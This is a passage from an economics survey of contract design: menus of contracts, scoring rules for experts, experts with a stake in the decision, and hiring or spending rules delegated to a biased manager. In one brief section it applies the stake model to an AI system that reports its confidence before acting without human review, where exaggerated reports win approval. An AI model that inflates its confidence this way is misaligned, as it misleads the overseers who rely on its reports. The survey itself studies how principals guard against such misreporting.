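They also show that small departures from multiplicative separability normally leave the single contract optimal. With large departures, a single contract can earn far less than a menu. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) constructs problems with only three types in which the ratio of the best menu's profit to the best single contract's profit grows in proportion to the number of actions. With two actions, the ratio can still grow with the logarithm of the number of types. If all types are equally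 likely and have the same costs, the ratio is at most of order n log T, for n actions and T types. Without those assumptions, the known upper bound is of order nT.

*A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (2024) proves that the multiple can still grow in proportion to the number of actions when types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. The two experts at the start of this section could only do one piece of research or not do it, but an agent with many possible actions can respond to each contract with a different action, which the principal can use to tell types apart. These results describe worst cases, so they don't indicate how much a menu is worth in an ordinary problem.

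A menu is no better than a single contract if every contract on it pays a fixed share of the principal's payoff, because every agent takes the largest share. Guruganesh and colleagues find that the principal can avoid this by offering lotteries over shares, with the share drawn before the agent chooses her action.

*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies an agent who can choose any distribution of output, at a cost that is either high or low. If higher outputs take increasingly more effort, a single contract is optimal exactly when a principal who knew the agent's cost would give the high-cost agent incentives no stronger than the low-cost agent's. An optimal menu never gives the low-cost agent stronger incentives than the high-cost agent, so if the principal would prefer to do that, the closest it can get is giving both the same contract.

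The condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose output x takes effort x², and effort a costs ka²/2, where k is 1 for the low-cost agent and 2 for the high-cost agent. A principal that knew k would pay the low-cost agent about 0.40x² and the high-cost agent 0.50x². The high-cost agent would have the stronger incentives, so one contract is not enough. But if the principal offered both contracts, the low-cost agent would also choose 0.50x². Liu shows that the principal must separate the agents by limiting which outputs a contract fully rewards, for instance by not rewarding the highest outputs in the high-cost agent's contract.

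### Choosing a bet after the research

Zermeño Vallés's conclusion that menus are usually valuable for experts is compatible with Gottlieb and Moreira, though the two seem to conflict. His expert chooses from the menu after learning, so the menu is a scoring rule. He compares it with a contract with a single payment scheme, in which pay depends on the decision and the outcome. Under that contract, the expert can't change how her pay varies with the outcome without also changing the decision.

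In his example, an expert advises a gambler on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The Celtics have an even chance of winning, and the odds make betting on them worthwhile whenever their chance is above 0.3. Research moves the expert's belief that the Celtics will win to 0.1 or 0.4, with probability one quarter each, or to 0.75, with probability one half. The gambler should bet on the Lakers only if the expert's belief is 0.1.

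Paying the expert 1 if the team she names wins gives her the strongest incentive to do research, which raises her expected pay from 0.5 to 0.75. But if she believes the Celtics have a 0.4 chance of winning, she would name the Lakers, although the gambler should bet on the Celtics. If her pay depends only on the gambler's bet and the result, the gambler has to pay her less for a winning bet on the Lakers, for example 2/3 instead of the 1 she gets for a winning bet on the Celtics. Her gain from research then falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and no other payments of this kind between 0 and 1 do better without distorting the gambler's bets.

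A menu solves the problem by adding an option in which the expert tells the gambler to bet on the Celtics but collects her own prize only if the Lakers win. She picks this option when her belief is 0.4, so the gambler makes the right bet and the expert keeps the full gain of 0.25 from her research.

Zermeño Vallés finds that it is almost always best to distort the decision somewhat to make the expert work harder when there is no menu. A menu removes the need for this distortion if the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. If rejecting a project hides the outcome, as it does for the funder, the principal may want to approve too many projects even with a menu, and in some ordinary cases the menu adds nothing.

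### Competition between experts

Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied a forecaster whose expertise the principal doesn't know. The forecaster can make her forecast of an average more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, and the principal can't verify the cost or the precision. Osband derived the best contracts with and without a menu for forecasters to choose from, and with and without competition between them. Using a menu to make forecasters sort themselves tended to be much less valuable than making them compete.

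One reason may be that a single rule already adapts to the forecaster's cost. As with the practice coin tosses in the previous section, a forecaster whose research is cheaper does more of it under the same rule, without having to reveal her cost.

Competition can reduce the rent that a better expert would otherwise keep. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2018) combines a scoring rule with an auction. The principal offers a rule whose expected payment equals the full value of the expert's information, minus a fee. Experts bid on the fee. The highest bidder gets the contract and pays the second-highest bid, so no expert gains by bidding more or less than the most she is willing to pay.

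The two experts have costs of 0.1 and 0.25. If a right decision is worth 1 to the principal and a wrong one nothing, research is worth 0.3, so the experts bid 0.2 and 0.05. The low-cost expert wins, pays 0.05 and keeps 0.15. The principal gains 0.05, the same as if it had employed the high-cost expert directly and watched her work. If the losing expert's cost were 0.12, the principal would gain 0.18.

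The auction works without knowledge of the experts' costs or methods, but the winner bears all the risk of the decision. In this example, she receives 0.45 if the decision is right and owes 0.55 if it is wrong, a debt that limited liability would rule out. The principal also hears from only one expert, and Braverman and Oshri consider this inability to combine experts' information the mechanism's main limitation.

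### Paying for the method instead of the result

Some principals can see which study a researcher carries out but not what it costs her. Wang (2026), in *Contracting for Information*, analyses this case, where the principal offers a menu of studies with a payment for each. Menus are useful here because the principal can ask researchers with different costs to do different studies and check that they do.

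Suppose a small study takes 1 unit of work and is worth 5 to the principal, while a large one takes 3 units and is worth 10. A unit of work costs the researcher either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The large study is efficient for both types, but the principal would have to pay 6 to get the high-cost researcher to do it, leaving a profit of 4. The principal does better by offering 2 for the small study and 4 for the large one. The high-cost researcher then does the small study and earns nothing beyond her costs. The low-cost researcher would earn 1 from either study and does the large one. The principal's average profit is 4.5.

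Wang proves that this pattern holds generally with two cost types. In the standard screening problem, the low-cost researcher does the efficient study, and the high-cost one does the efficient amount or less. The principal can contract on the study itself in that problem, so its profit there is an upper limit on what it could earn by paying according to the outcome, as a scoring rule does.

Wang then lets the researcher make a hidden investment, such as building a data set, before she learns her cost. Suppose the investment raises the chance of a low cost from 0.5 to 0.7, which increases the expected surplus from 5.5 to 6.1. It is then worth making if it costs less than 0.6. But the researcher pays for it herself, and her only reward is the extra rent she earns if her cost turns out to be low. If the investment costs 0.5, that rent must be at least 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The principal could then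 earn at most 4.28, less than the 4.5 it earns with the original menu and no investment, so it keeps that menu and the researcher does not invest, even though the investment is worthwhile.

With two cost types, the principal may induce too little investment but never too much. Wang gives an example with three types in which the principal pays for an investment that costs more than it adds to the surplus. The need to reward investment can also lead the high-cost researcher to do more research, sometimes the efficient amount.

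A researcher's private information may also arrive while she works. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies an agent who works on a project of unknown quality and may privately make a favourable finding, such as a promising microscope reading, before any success that the principal can verify. Li proves that an optimal contract can ignore reports of such findings and pay only for success, with a bonus that depends on its timing. Because the agent can hide a finding to keep a higher bonus, the principal can't vary her pay much with her reports. The bonus is high and rising during an early research stage, then falls to a low, constant level at which only an agent who has made a finding continues.

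### Testing what someone knows

Sometimes the principal wants to find out how skilled an expert is but can offer only a job or a pass mark, not payments. Dasgupta (2023), in *Screening Knowledge*, studies an examiner who tests a candidate on one claim that is either true or false. The candidate always wants to pass, and the examiner wants to pass only candidates with certain beliefs, usually the more accurate ones. Dasgupta proves that the best test never needs more than three possible answers, which amount to "true", "false" and "uncertain", even though the examiner could ask for an exact probability and vary the chance of passing with it in any way that keeps the candidate honest.

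The limits on the chance of passing explain why so few answers are enough. As the candidate becomes more confident that the claim is true, her chance of passing if it is true can only rise, and her chance of passing if it is false can only fall. For her to answer honestly, these two changes must be in a fixed ratio at each belief. The examiner chooses the beliefs at which the changes happen, subject to only two limits, because neither chance can move by more than 100 percentage points. The examiner's objective is an average over candidates, so the problem is linear, and with two limits its solution needs at most two thresholds, which divide the candidates into at most three groups.

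A test might pass every correct answer, fail every wrong one, and pass 70 percent of "uncertain" answers whether or not the claim is true. Candidates who think the claim is between 30 and 70 percent likely to be true then choose "uncertain". The examiner may want this because a moderate belief is weak evidence of a candidate's quality, whether or not the claim is true. If the test offered only "true" and "false", these candidates would pass or fail largely by luck. Dasgupta connects this result to deducting marks for wrong answers but not for blank ones, a practice the American SAT and Advanced Placement exams have since dropped.

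A question with an obvious answer is harder to use. If almost everyone thinks a claim is true, the examiner may want candidates to answer "true" only if they are at least 70 percent sure. She can do this by passing every correct "false" but only 43 percent of correct "true" answers, or by passing every correct answer and also 57 percent of wrong "false" answers. Dasgupta shows that the best test fails a correct answer only if it is the obvious one, and passes a wrong answer only if it is the surprising one. An examiner who can choose the question avoids both distortions by picking one without an obvious answer. The best test is then a plain true-or-false test that rewards only correct answers.

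## What changes when the expert cares about the decision?

The candidate in Dasgupta's test cared only about passing, and most of the earlier experts cared only about their pay. Many advisers care about both the decision and their pay. A division manager who forecasts demand for a new product may gain staff and influence if the company launches it, however well it sells. Her *stake* is what she gains from the decision, apart from any payment. The principal scores her report and also bases the decision on it, so she can get the decision she wants by reporting falsely.

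Suppose the principal pays the expert 1 − (x − r)², where x is the outcome and r is her report, and approves the project if she reports 0.7 or more. Suppose also that approval is worth 0.04 to the expert. Overstating her belief by 0.2 lowers her expected payment by 0.2² = 0.04, so she is willing to exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get the project approved. Every expert with a belief between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore reports exactly 0.7. The principal can't tell these experts apart, and if its break-even belief is 0.7, it approves projects it should reject.

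Larger payments reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it. If the principal multiplied the score by 100, experts with beliefs between 0.68 and 0.7 would still exaggerate. Giving the expert a share in the principal's payoff doesn't eliminate it either, because the expert still has their own stake in the decision.

### Charging for the decision

A principal that knows the stake can cancel it by paying the quadratic score and deducting 0.04 whenever it approves. Approval then gives the expert no net benefit, so her report affects her payoff only through the score, and she does best by reporting honestly.

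Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls such a payment a *compensation rule*. The expert's total payoff is her payment plus the value to her of the decision that her report brings about. She reports honestly exactly when this total follows a proper scoring rule, so the payment must equal a proper score minus the decision's value to her. This value may depend on the outcome. If the manager gains influence from a launch but loses it when the product fails, the deduction has to differ between success and failure.

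The deduction can make a payment negative. An expert who reports 1 and is wrong scores zero and owes 0.04. The principal can avoid this by adding 0.04 to every payment, which means paying her 0.04 for a rejection instead of charging her 0.04 for an approval.

The principal may also have to compensate her for rejections to get her to take part. If she thinks the principal would approve without her advice, she loses 0.04 by giving advice that leads to a rejection. The cheapest rule that makes her willing to take part, whatever she expects the principal to do without her, pays her the difference in value to her between her favourite decision and the actual one. Here that is 0.04 after a rejection and nothing after an approval. But this rule alone leaves her indifferent between all reports, so the principal has to add a strictly proper score to give her a reason to be honest. Boutilier notes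 that compensation is cheapest when the expert's stake is small or her interests mostly agree with the principal's.

The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the principal will decide. The principal can announce the score and promise to deduct from her reward the value to her of whatever decision it makes. Keeping the decision rule secret without making this deduction reduces the expert's temptation to lie but doesn't remove it, because she can still guess roughly what threshold the principal will use.

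### When the principal knows the stake only roughly

Suppose the principal knows that the expert's value for each decision lies in a range of width δ, and deducts an estimate within that range from her score. Boutilier shows that the expert can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The worst case arises when the principal underestimates her value for one decision by δ and overestimates it for another by δ. If the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, its errors for any two decisions differ by at most δ, so the expert can gain at most δ.

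If δ is 0.01 and the principal uses midpoints, the quadratic rule limits the expert's misreport to 0.1, since a larger one would lose her more than 0.01. The misreport harms the principal only if it changes the decision. Suppose the project is worth 30 if it succeeds and −70 if it fails, so the principal breaks even at 0.7. If an expert with a belief of 0.6 gets it approved, the principal's expected loss is 10. Boutilier's general bound on the loss multiplies the largest possible misreport by the rate at which the decisions' values diverge as the belief changes. The principal can therefore lower its loss by choosing a convex curve G that bends sharply near the bar. G can bend less at beliefs where a misreport wouldn't change the decision.

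In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) study several experts who all have a stake in the decision. They calculate how much manipulation remains under the best possible mechanism, depending on the size of the stakes, the principal's budget, the number of experts and how sensitive the decision is to their reports. For the case where the stake is a bribe from an outsider, they find the budget the principal needs to make bribery pointless.

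### Why asking only for the belief fails

Now suppose the stake may be 0.04 or 0.06, and the principal charges 0.05 for approval. An expert with the higher stake still gains 0.01 from approval, so she exaggerates a belief between 0.6 and 0.7. An expert with the lower stake loses 0.01 from approval, so she understates a belief between 0.7 and 0.8. Any other charge also gives at least one of them a reason to lie.

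Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves that more elaborate payments can't solve this problem. Suppose the principal asks only for the expert's belief, and an expert with any given belief could have either of two different stakes in the decision. If honesty is always optimal for the expert, the probability of approval must be the same after every report. The principal can still reward accurate forecasts but can't use them to make the decision. This holds no matter how close the two stakes are.

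The proof uses the tangent argument again. For each stake, a curve shows what an honest expert expects to earn, including her stake, at each belief. Each report gives a straight line, and a higher stake raises this line without changing its slope. For honesty to be optimal at both stakes, the line for report p must touch the low-stake curve at p, and the raised line must touch the high-stake curve at p. The two curves therefore have the same slope at every belief, except possibly at kinks, which are too few to matter, so the vertical distance between the curves is constant. This distance equals the difference between the stakes multiplied by the probability of approval after report p, so that probability can't vary with p.

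Boutilier had suggested that a principal unsure of the stake could restore honesty by deciding at random near the bar, with approval gradually more likely as the report rose. Cowgill's theorem covers random decisions, so under its conditions this can't produce exact honesty. Approximate honesty is still possible, since with the charge of 0.05 neither expert misreports by more than 0.1.

### Selling the decision

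The expert's type now includes her stake, so under the revelation principle the contract depends on both her belief and her stake. In Cowgill's main example, a manufacturer is considering a larger factory, which would gain it 1 if demand is high and lose it 1 if demand is low. A division manager privately believes that demand will be high with probability p, and she values the expansion at θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently of p.

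Under the best contract, the firm expands the factory when θ + p is at least 1, where θ is the manager's stake in the expansion and p is her belief that demand will be high. She pays 1 if the firm expands and demand turns out low, and nothing otherwise. Since she expects to pay 1 − p for an expansion, she wants one exactly when θ is at least 1 − p. If her belief is 0.6, she asks for the expansion with a stake of 0.5 but not with a stake of 0.3.

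The firm takes the manager's stake into account because she will pay for the decision she wants. At a belief of 0.3, expansion loses the firm 0.4 on average, but a manager with a stake of 0.8 accepts an expected charge of 0.7, so the firm gains 0.3 overall. If all beliefs are equally likely, the firm's average profit is 1/3, compared with 1/4 under the best fixed price for expansion, 0.5. Even if the firm could observe the manager's belief, it would earn no more than 1/3, so in this example it loses nothing by not observing it.

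The contract doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the manager never has to state her belief. She only says whether she wants the expansion on these terms, and her answer depends on both her belief and her stake. So a contract with two possible messages does as well as any screening contract, even though the expert's type has two dimensions. If the firm doesn't expand, it also doesn't need to find out what demand would have been.

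But the manager must be able to pay 1 when demand is low. Cowgill requires only that she expect to gain from taking part, and notes that limited liability could change the best design. A principal that can't use payments at all has to limit the expert's choices instead.

### Why some decision rules cost more than others

More generally, the principal can approve whenever the expert's stake reaches a cutoff c(p) that depends on her belief. In the factory example, c(p) = 1 − p. The cutoff works like a price, since an expert with belief p expects to pay c(p) more if the principal approves than if it rejects. The principal may also have to leave every expert with belief p a minimum payoff, R(p), including those it rejects. An honest expert therefore earns the larger of

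R(p) and R(p) + θ − c(p).

For any given stake, this payoff must be convex in her belief, again because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. An expert with the lowest stake earns R(p), so R must be convex. An expert with the highest stake earns R(p) − c(p) plus a constant, so R − c must be convex too. Cowgill proves that these two conditions are also sufficient, as long as R is never negative. If the cutoff is straight or bends downwards, the principal can set R to zero everywhere. If it bends upwards, R must bend upwards at least as much.

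To see why this costs money, suppose all beliefs are equally likely and the lowest stake is 0. The principal wants the cutoff to fall linearly from 0.4 at a belief of 0 to zero at a belief of 0.8, and to stay there. Below 0.8, it can collect the right price by charging 0.4 after a failure and paying 0.1 after a success. But an expert with a belief of 0.9 can claim a belief below 0.8 and take these terms, which pay her 0.05 on average. The principal must therefore leave her 0.05 even if her stake is zero. Such rents average 0.01 over all beliefs.

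Cowgill gives a general formula for the minimum rent. Each upward change in the cutoff's slope, at a belief t, costs the size of the change multiplied by

E[max(Q − t, 0)] − max(μ − t, 0),

where Q is the expert's belief, which the principal doesn't know, and μ is its average. In the example, the slope rises by 0.5 at a belief of 0.8, where the weight is 0.02. The same weight measured the incentive for research when the principal chose where to bend the curve G. There a high weight made a bend more useful, but here it makes the bend more expensive.

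No payments can implement a cutoff that jumps at some belief, because R and R − c are both convex and so neither can jump. This rules out approving every project when the belief is above a certain level and none when it is below, whatever the expert's stake.

### Choosing the cutoff

If the principal could observe the belief, it would choose the cutoff z at each belief to maximise

[V(p) + z] × Pr(θ ≥ z | p),

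where V(p) is the expected value of approval to the principal. Cowgill shows that, under mild conditions, this cutoff remains optimal when the belief is private exactly when it never bends upwards. If it does bend upwards, the principal does better by choosing a different cutoff.

In a second version of the factory example, the manager's belief lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and more optimistic managers tend to have larger stakes. The cutoff that would be best with observable beliefs now bends upwards. With that cutoff, the firm would earn 0.300 before paying 0.020 in rent. The straight cutoff 23/24 − p lowers earnings before rent by only 0.0002 and requires no rent, so the firm's profit is 7.1 percent higher.

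The gain from using the manager's belief at all is much smaller. The best fixed price for expansion, which ignores her belief, earns about 1.2 percent less than the best contract. Expansion has a positive expected value for the firm at every belief she might hold, so the firm has little reason to change its decision based on her forecast.

A straight cutoff isn't always best. Cowgill constructs a case in which the best cutoff falls until it reaches the lowest possible stake and then stays there. The principal pays the rent for this upward kink.

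The principal could also use a lottery, approving some types with a probability between zero and one. For a given belief, this is equivalent to drawing the cutoff at random. If the objective above is concave in z, the principal earns at least as much by replacing the random cutoff with its average, and can keep the same R. A fixed cutoff at each belief is then optimal among all mechanisms. This condition holds when stakes are spread evenly over a range. If the objective is not concave, a lottery may do better, although Cowgill gives an example in which a fixed cutoff is still optimal.

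### Moving the bar instead

In the opening example, the bar was 0.7 and everyone with a belief of at least 0.5 got her project approved. For a principal that breaks even at 0.5, each of those decisions is right. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) builds on this observation. It keeps the scoring rule fixed and allows no compensating payment, so the principal controls only the approval rule. One application is an AI system that reports its confidence before it may act without human review, and whose reward for accuracy was already fixed during training.

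The principal should set the bar for approval so that an expert who holds the principal's break-even belief would lose exactly her stake by exaggerating up to the bar. Under the quadratic rule, the bar is the break-even belief plus the square root of the stake, so a break-even belief of 0.5 and a stake of 0.04 give 0.5 + √0.04 = 0.7. Experts with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 exaggerate and get approval, while those below 0.5 would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. The method works for every strictly proper rule, provided the stake isn't too large. The principal doesn't need to know how common each belief is.

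Lovén and Tarkoma reach a different conclusion from Cowgill because they assume that the principal knows the stake and wants correct decisions rather than honest reports. Under their assumptions, a charge equal to the stake would make reports honest but wouldn't improve any decision.

Suppose the stake could be either 0.04 or 0.06. With a bar of 0.7, an expert with the smaller stake would get approval from a belief of 0.5 upwards, and one with the larger stake from about 0.455. The decision would then depend on both belief and stake, as in Cowgill's contracts. For a belief p below the bar, the expert would get approval if the stake were at least (0.7 − p)². This cutoff is convex in p, and the quadratic rule's payments give R the matching curvature. So a principal that asks only for a belief can still act on the answer, but must accept that some answers will be false.

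The bar can be gradual. With the same numbers, the probability of approval can rise linearly from zero at a report of 0.6 to one at 0.7 without changing the decisions. If it rises more slowly, some decisions go wrong, but when the shortfall in slope is small, the loss is only proportional to its cube.

Raising the bar for approval does not work when the expert's stake is large. Under the quadratic rule, an expert with a belief of 0.5 loses only 0.25 in expected score by claiming to be certain, so if her stake in approval is 0.5, no bar will deter her. The principal can instead approve only half of the reports of certainty. This halves the value of claiming certainty and again excludes everyone with a belief below 0.5, but the principal then turns down half of the projects it should approve.

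Exaggerated reports also do harm if anyone else relies on them. A doctor who reads a risk score of 0.7 needs to know whether the expert believes the risk is 0.5 or 0.7. If the probability of approval equalled the report, an expert with a stake of 0.04 would report 0.02 more than she believes, and readers could subtract the difference. But under that rule the principal would approve a project with a 40 percent chance of success 42 percent of the time.

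## When can a delegated selection be governed by an average score?

A firm can't easily charge a hiring manager for a poor hire, so it may instead have to limit whom she can choose. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, asks how to set those limits when the firm has a test result for every applicant and the manager has interviewed them all. A bank faces the same problem when it has credit scores and a loan officer has met the borrowers.

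### What the firm and the manager know

Each applicant has a quality Q that nobody observes directly. The firm and the manager both see the test result T, which Frankel calls hard information. Only the manager sees the soft information S from the interview, and she has a bias B for or against each applicant. The firm wants the highest average Q among the people hired, while the manager wants the highest average Q + B. Her estimate of Q + B is the applicant's *appeal*, U. The firm must fill a fixed share of places, and the pool is so large that the firm knows how quality and test results are distributed in it. There are no payments.

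The firm can let the manager choose freely, or it can hire by the test alone and reject good applicants who test badly. Between these extremes, a contract can fix the share of applicants she must accept at each test result and let her choose which ones.

No contract can make the manager distinguish between two applicants with the same test result and the same appeal, even if one is better and the other is only more to her taste. The firm can therefore use only the average quality of applicants with a given test result and appeal. It would like to hire everyone for whom this average is above a cutoff, set to fill the places. If average quality rises with appeal at every test result, the firm can do this by fixing an acceptance rate for each result. The manager fills each quota with the applicants who appeal to her most, who also have the highest average quality. The last person hired has the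 same expected quality at every test result, so the firm wouldn't want to move a place from one result to another.

Average quality rises with appeal if the bias is independent of the soft information and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution. It can fall if the bias clusters around separate values. Suppose that, at some test result, the manager's estimates of quality run from 40 to 60 and her bias is either 0 or 30. An applicant with an appeal of 60 then has an estimated quality of 60, but one with an appeal of 70 has an estimate of only 40. The firm may want her to treat a range of such applicants alike. Frankel shows that the firm needs a lottery to do this at no more than one test result, and at none if test results vary continuously.

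### Five applicants and two places

Suppose the test score equals the quality predicted from the test alone. Suppose also that, on average, half of any gap between appeal and score reflects what the manager learned in the interview and the other half reflects bias. Expected quality is then midway between score and appeal.

| Applicant | Test score | Appeal to the manager | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
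| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| E | 50 | 80 | 65 |

Hiring by the test alone selects A and B, with an average quality of 65. A manager with a free choice hires D and E, with an average of 70. If she may instead hire any two people whose scores average at least 75, she can still hire D, her favourite, but only alongside someone who scores at least 90. She hires A and D, the two best applicants, with an average quality of 72.5.

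The floor makes the manager choose as if each applicant were worth their appeal plus a fixed amount for each test point. If that amount is 1, the five applicants are worth 140, 120, 130, 150 and 130 to her, so she picks D and A. The firm would choose this amount itself, because appeal plus score is twice the expected quality. With so few applicants, other amounts near 1 would lead to the same choice. But a floor can be too high. At 80, she can no longer hire D, so she hires A and C, whose average quality, 67.5, is lower than if she had a free choice.

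### Why one number can replace a quota at every score

Let c(t) be the lowest appeal at which the firm wants to hire someone with test result t. Give each applicant the score −c(t), and set the floor at the average score of the group the firm wants. The total appeal of any group is then the sum of two parts:

total of U = total of [U − c(T)] + total of c(T).

The first part is largest when the group contains exactly the people whose appeal is above their cutoff, which is the firm's preferred group. The second part is the negative of the group's total score, so the floor puts an upper limit on it, which the firm's preferred group reaches. The manager therefore finds no other permitted group more appealing. The firm can multiply the score by any positive number or add a constant, as long as it adjusts the floor to match.

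In the table, the firm wants to hire anyone whose test score and appeal add up to at least a fixed total, so c(t) is a constant minus t, and the firm can use the test score itself as the score to average.

### What the normal distribution adds

Suppose that quality, the errors in the test and the interview, and the biases are all independent and normal. Expected quality is then a linear function of test result and appeal, as it would be for any elliptical distribution. The cutoff c(t) is therefore a straight line that falls as t rises, and the firm can simply set a floor on the average test result. Frankel's formulas imply that the price of a test point, in units of appeal, is

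(σ_B² / η) × ρ.

Here σ_B² is the variance of the bias, η is the variance of the manager's quality estimates among applicants with the same test result, and ρ is the rise in expected quality for each extra test point. The price is zero for an unbiased manager, who should be left to choose freely, and it grows without limit as her interviews become uninformative. It doesn't depend on how many people the firm hires.

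Frankel's *Supplement to "Selecting Applicants"* (2021) works through a case in which quality, interview errors and biases each have a variance of 1, test errors have a variance of 4, and the firm hires a third of the applicants. The price is 0.56. The average applicant has a quality of zero, and a firm that could see quality directly would hire applicants with an average quality of 1.09.

| Hiring rule | Average test result of those hired | Average quality of those hired |
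|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 2.44 | 0.488 |
| Manager chooses freely | 0.87 | 0.486 |
| Floor on the average test result | 2.01 | 0.591 |

Both extremes lose the same amount here, for opposite reasons. With the floor in place, the manager accepts 2 percent of applicants with a test result of −2, 22 percent at 0, 71 percent at 2 and 97 percent at 4. If her biases were stronger, the firm would want these rates to rise more steeply with the test result, but she would want them to rise less steeply.

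### When the test result is the wrong score

Hard information may include a degree, years of experience and several tests, and the score has to combine them into one number. The quality they jointly predict is the wrong score to use if the manager judges some applicants more accurately than others.

Suppose the firm wants to hire people with an expected quality of at least 70. For internal candidates, half of the gap between appeal and predicted quality reflects a real difference in quality. For external candidates, whom the manager knows less well, only a quarter does. An internal candidate with a predicted quality of 60 then needs an appeal of 80, and an external one needs 100, so the external candidate's score must be 20 points lower. If predicted quality is 80, the internal candidate needs an appeal of 60 and the external one only 40, so the external candidate's score must be 20 points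 higher. The firm must therefore give hard information more weight in the score where soft information is poor. The score also depends on the number of places. If the firm hires fewer people and its cutoff rises to 75, the external candidate's score must be 30 points lower in the first case and 10 points higher in the second.

The score sometimes has to penalize higher test results. Suppose quality is the sum of technical and social skill, the test measures technical skill, and only the manager can judge social skill. If she counts social skill double, she hires people with too little technical skill, so the firm needs to set a minimum for their average test result. If she counts social skill only half, she relies on the test too much, and the firm needs to set a maximum instead. When this is her only bias, the appropriate limit gets the firm the same hires as if it could judge social skill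 itself. The right average is the same in both cases, so a firm that doesn't know the direction of her bias can require that exact average.

### How large the pool must be

The theory assumes a very large pool. In a small one, every applicant may have a different test result, so a separate quota for each result would leave the manager no choice. The firm could instead group applicants into bands by score and set a quota for each band. Wider bands give her more choice, but they also let her favour applicants with weaker scores within a band.

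A floor avoids bands, but the firm has to decide whether to set it before or after seeing the scores. In Frankel's simulations of the numerical case above, a floor fixed in advance could not be met in about 38 percent of pools of 12, and the firm then had to hire by the test alone. A better floor is a weighted average of the scores in each pool, with weights taken from the ideal acceptance rates. The table gives the share of the possible gain over hiring by the test alone, using the best band width for each pool.

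| Places and applicants | Quotas by band | Floor fixed in advance | Floor adjusted to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 59% | 32% | 72% |
| 8 of 24 | 71% | 43% | 82% |
| 16 of 48 | 80% | 62% | 93% |
| 32 of 96 | 85% | 77% | 96% |

The "possible gain" is measured against an upper limit that perhaps no contract can reach in a small pool, so the adjusted floor may be closer to the best contract than these figures suggest.

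This assumes that the manager sees the test results. If the firm can hide them, it can do much better. It asks her to report her interview signal for every applicant, then checks whether her reports vary as much as honest reports would and are as closely related to the hidden results. If they fail either check, the firm hires at random, which she likes less. The hidden results play the role that the outcome plays in a scoring rule. When the firm knows the manager's skill and bias, this method gets it all the information from her interviews, and in the numerical case average quality rises from 0.591 to 0.813.

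### A manager of unknown skill or bias

The firm may not know how well a manager judges people or how biased she is. It could then let her choose from a menu of acceptance rates, as with paid experts of unknown skill. Whether the menu helps depends on what the firm is unsure about.

Suppose the test and interviews are the same, but only the bias is unknown, with a variance of either 1 or 0.25. The firm would like an average test result of 2.01 from the more biased manager and 1.71 from the less biased one. Left alone, the more biased manager would choose an average of 0.87 and the less biased one 1.22. The firm would like to give only the less biased manager the lower floor, but the more biased one wants it even more, so no menu can get each manager to choose the floor the firm intends. If the two are equally likely, the firm does best by setting one floor of about 1.86. Frankel proves that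 when only the bias is unknown, a single required average is optimal however the biases are distributed.

Uncertainty about skill is different because a manager who learns little from interviews prefers to rely more on the test, and the firm wants this too. Suppose the bias has a known variance of 0.04, and one manager learns as much from interviews as before while the other learns nothing. The firm wants an average score of 1.51 from the skilled manager and 2.44 from the unskilled one, which is the result of hiring by the test alone. A floor of 1.51 already acts as a menu, because it lets each manager choose any average at or above it. The skilled manager chooses 1.51 and the unskilled one chooses 2.23.

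With only these two kinds of manager, though, the firm can improve on the floor. It can allow an average of 1.51 or hiring by the test alone, and nothing in between. The unskilled manager values the first option at 0.474 and the second at 0.488, so she hires by the test, as the firm wants. If there are also managers of middling skill, banning the middle of the range has a drawback, because some of them will move down to 1.51 instead of up to hiring by the test.

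Frankel's condition for a single floor to be optimal compares these two groups. A manager's choices depend only on how widely appeal varies, for her, among applicants with the same test result. Let s be the standard deviation of this appeal, and let v(s) be the gain in expected quality that one standard deviation of appeal represents, averaged over all managers with that s. Let H(s) be the share of managers whose standard deviation is at most s, and h(s) the density. If s has a continuous density over a bounded range, v is continuous, and

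H(s) + [s − v(s)] · h(s)

never falls as s rises, then no menu or lottery does better than a single floor on the average test result. When the firm knows the bias, it is enough that h never falls. Managers with a larger s want lower averages, so a rising density means that a ban on the middle of the range would push more of them down than up. The example with two kinds of manager fails the condition because there is nobody in between.

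The floor also depends on the firm's commitment to it, because a manager whose hires score well above the floor on average shows that she has little information or little bias. The firm would then want her to follow the test even more closely.

### One budget for several decisions

An average-score floor links many yes-or-no decisions, so the manager has to make up for leniency towards one applicant with strictness towards another. A firm can link decisions about amounts in the same way. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions can be exactly optimal when the agent's bias is constant, and that ceilings of a suitable shape come close to the first best when there are many independent decisions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2026) characterizes when a single budget is the best possible contract for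 a given number of decisions, which may be small.

In a version of his main example, a manager sets spending on two projects. Her ideal amounts are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 million. The firm would like to spend 0.6 million less on each project, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. If the firm had to treat the projects separately, this bias would be too large for it to gain from giving her any discretion, so it would fix each amount at 0.9 million. Instead, it can fix the total at 1.8 million and let her divide it. If her ideal amounts are 1.9 and 1.3 million, she chooses 1.2 and 0.6 million, close to the 1.3 and 0.7 million that the firm would choose. The firm's average loss is half what it would be with two fixed amounts.

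The budget works because the manager and the firm disagree about the total but agree about the difference between the projects. It also helps that the total she wants averages 3 million whatever gap she wants between the two amounts, so the firm has no reason to vary the budget with the way she divides it. Kleiner shows that a fixed total is the best contract in this example whenever the bias is at least half a million per project, and that the result isn't limited to evenly spread amounts.

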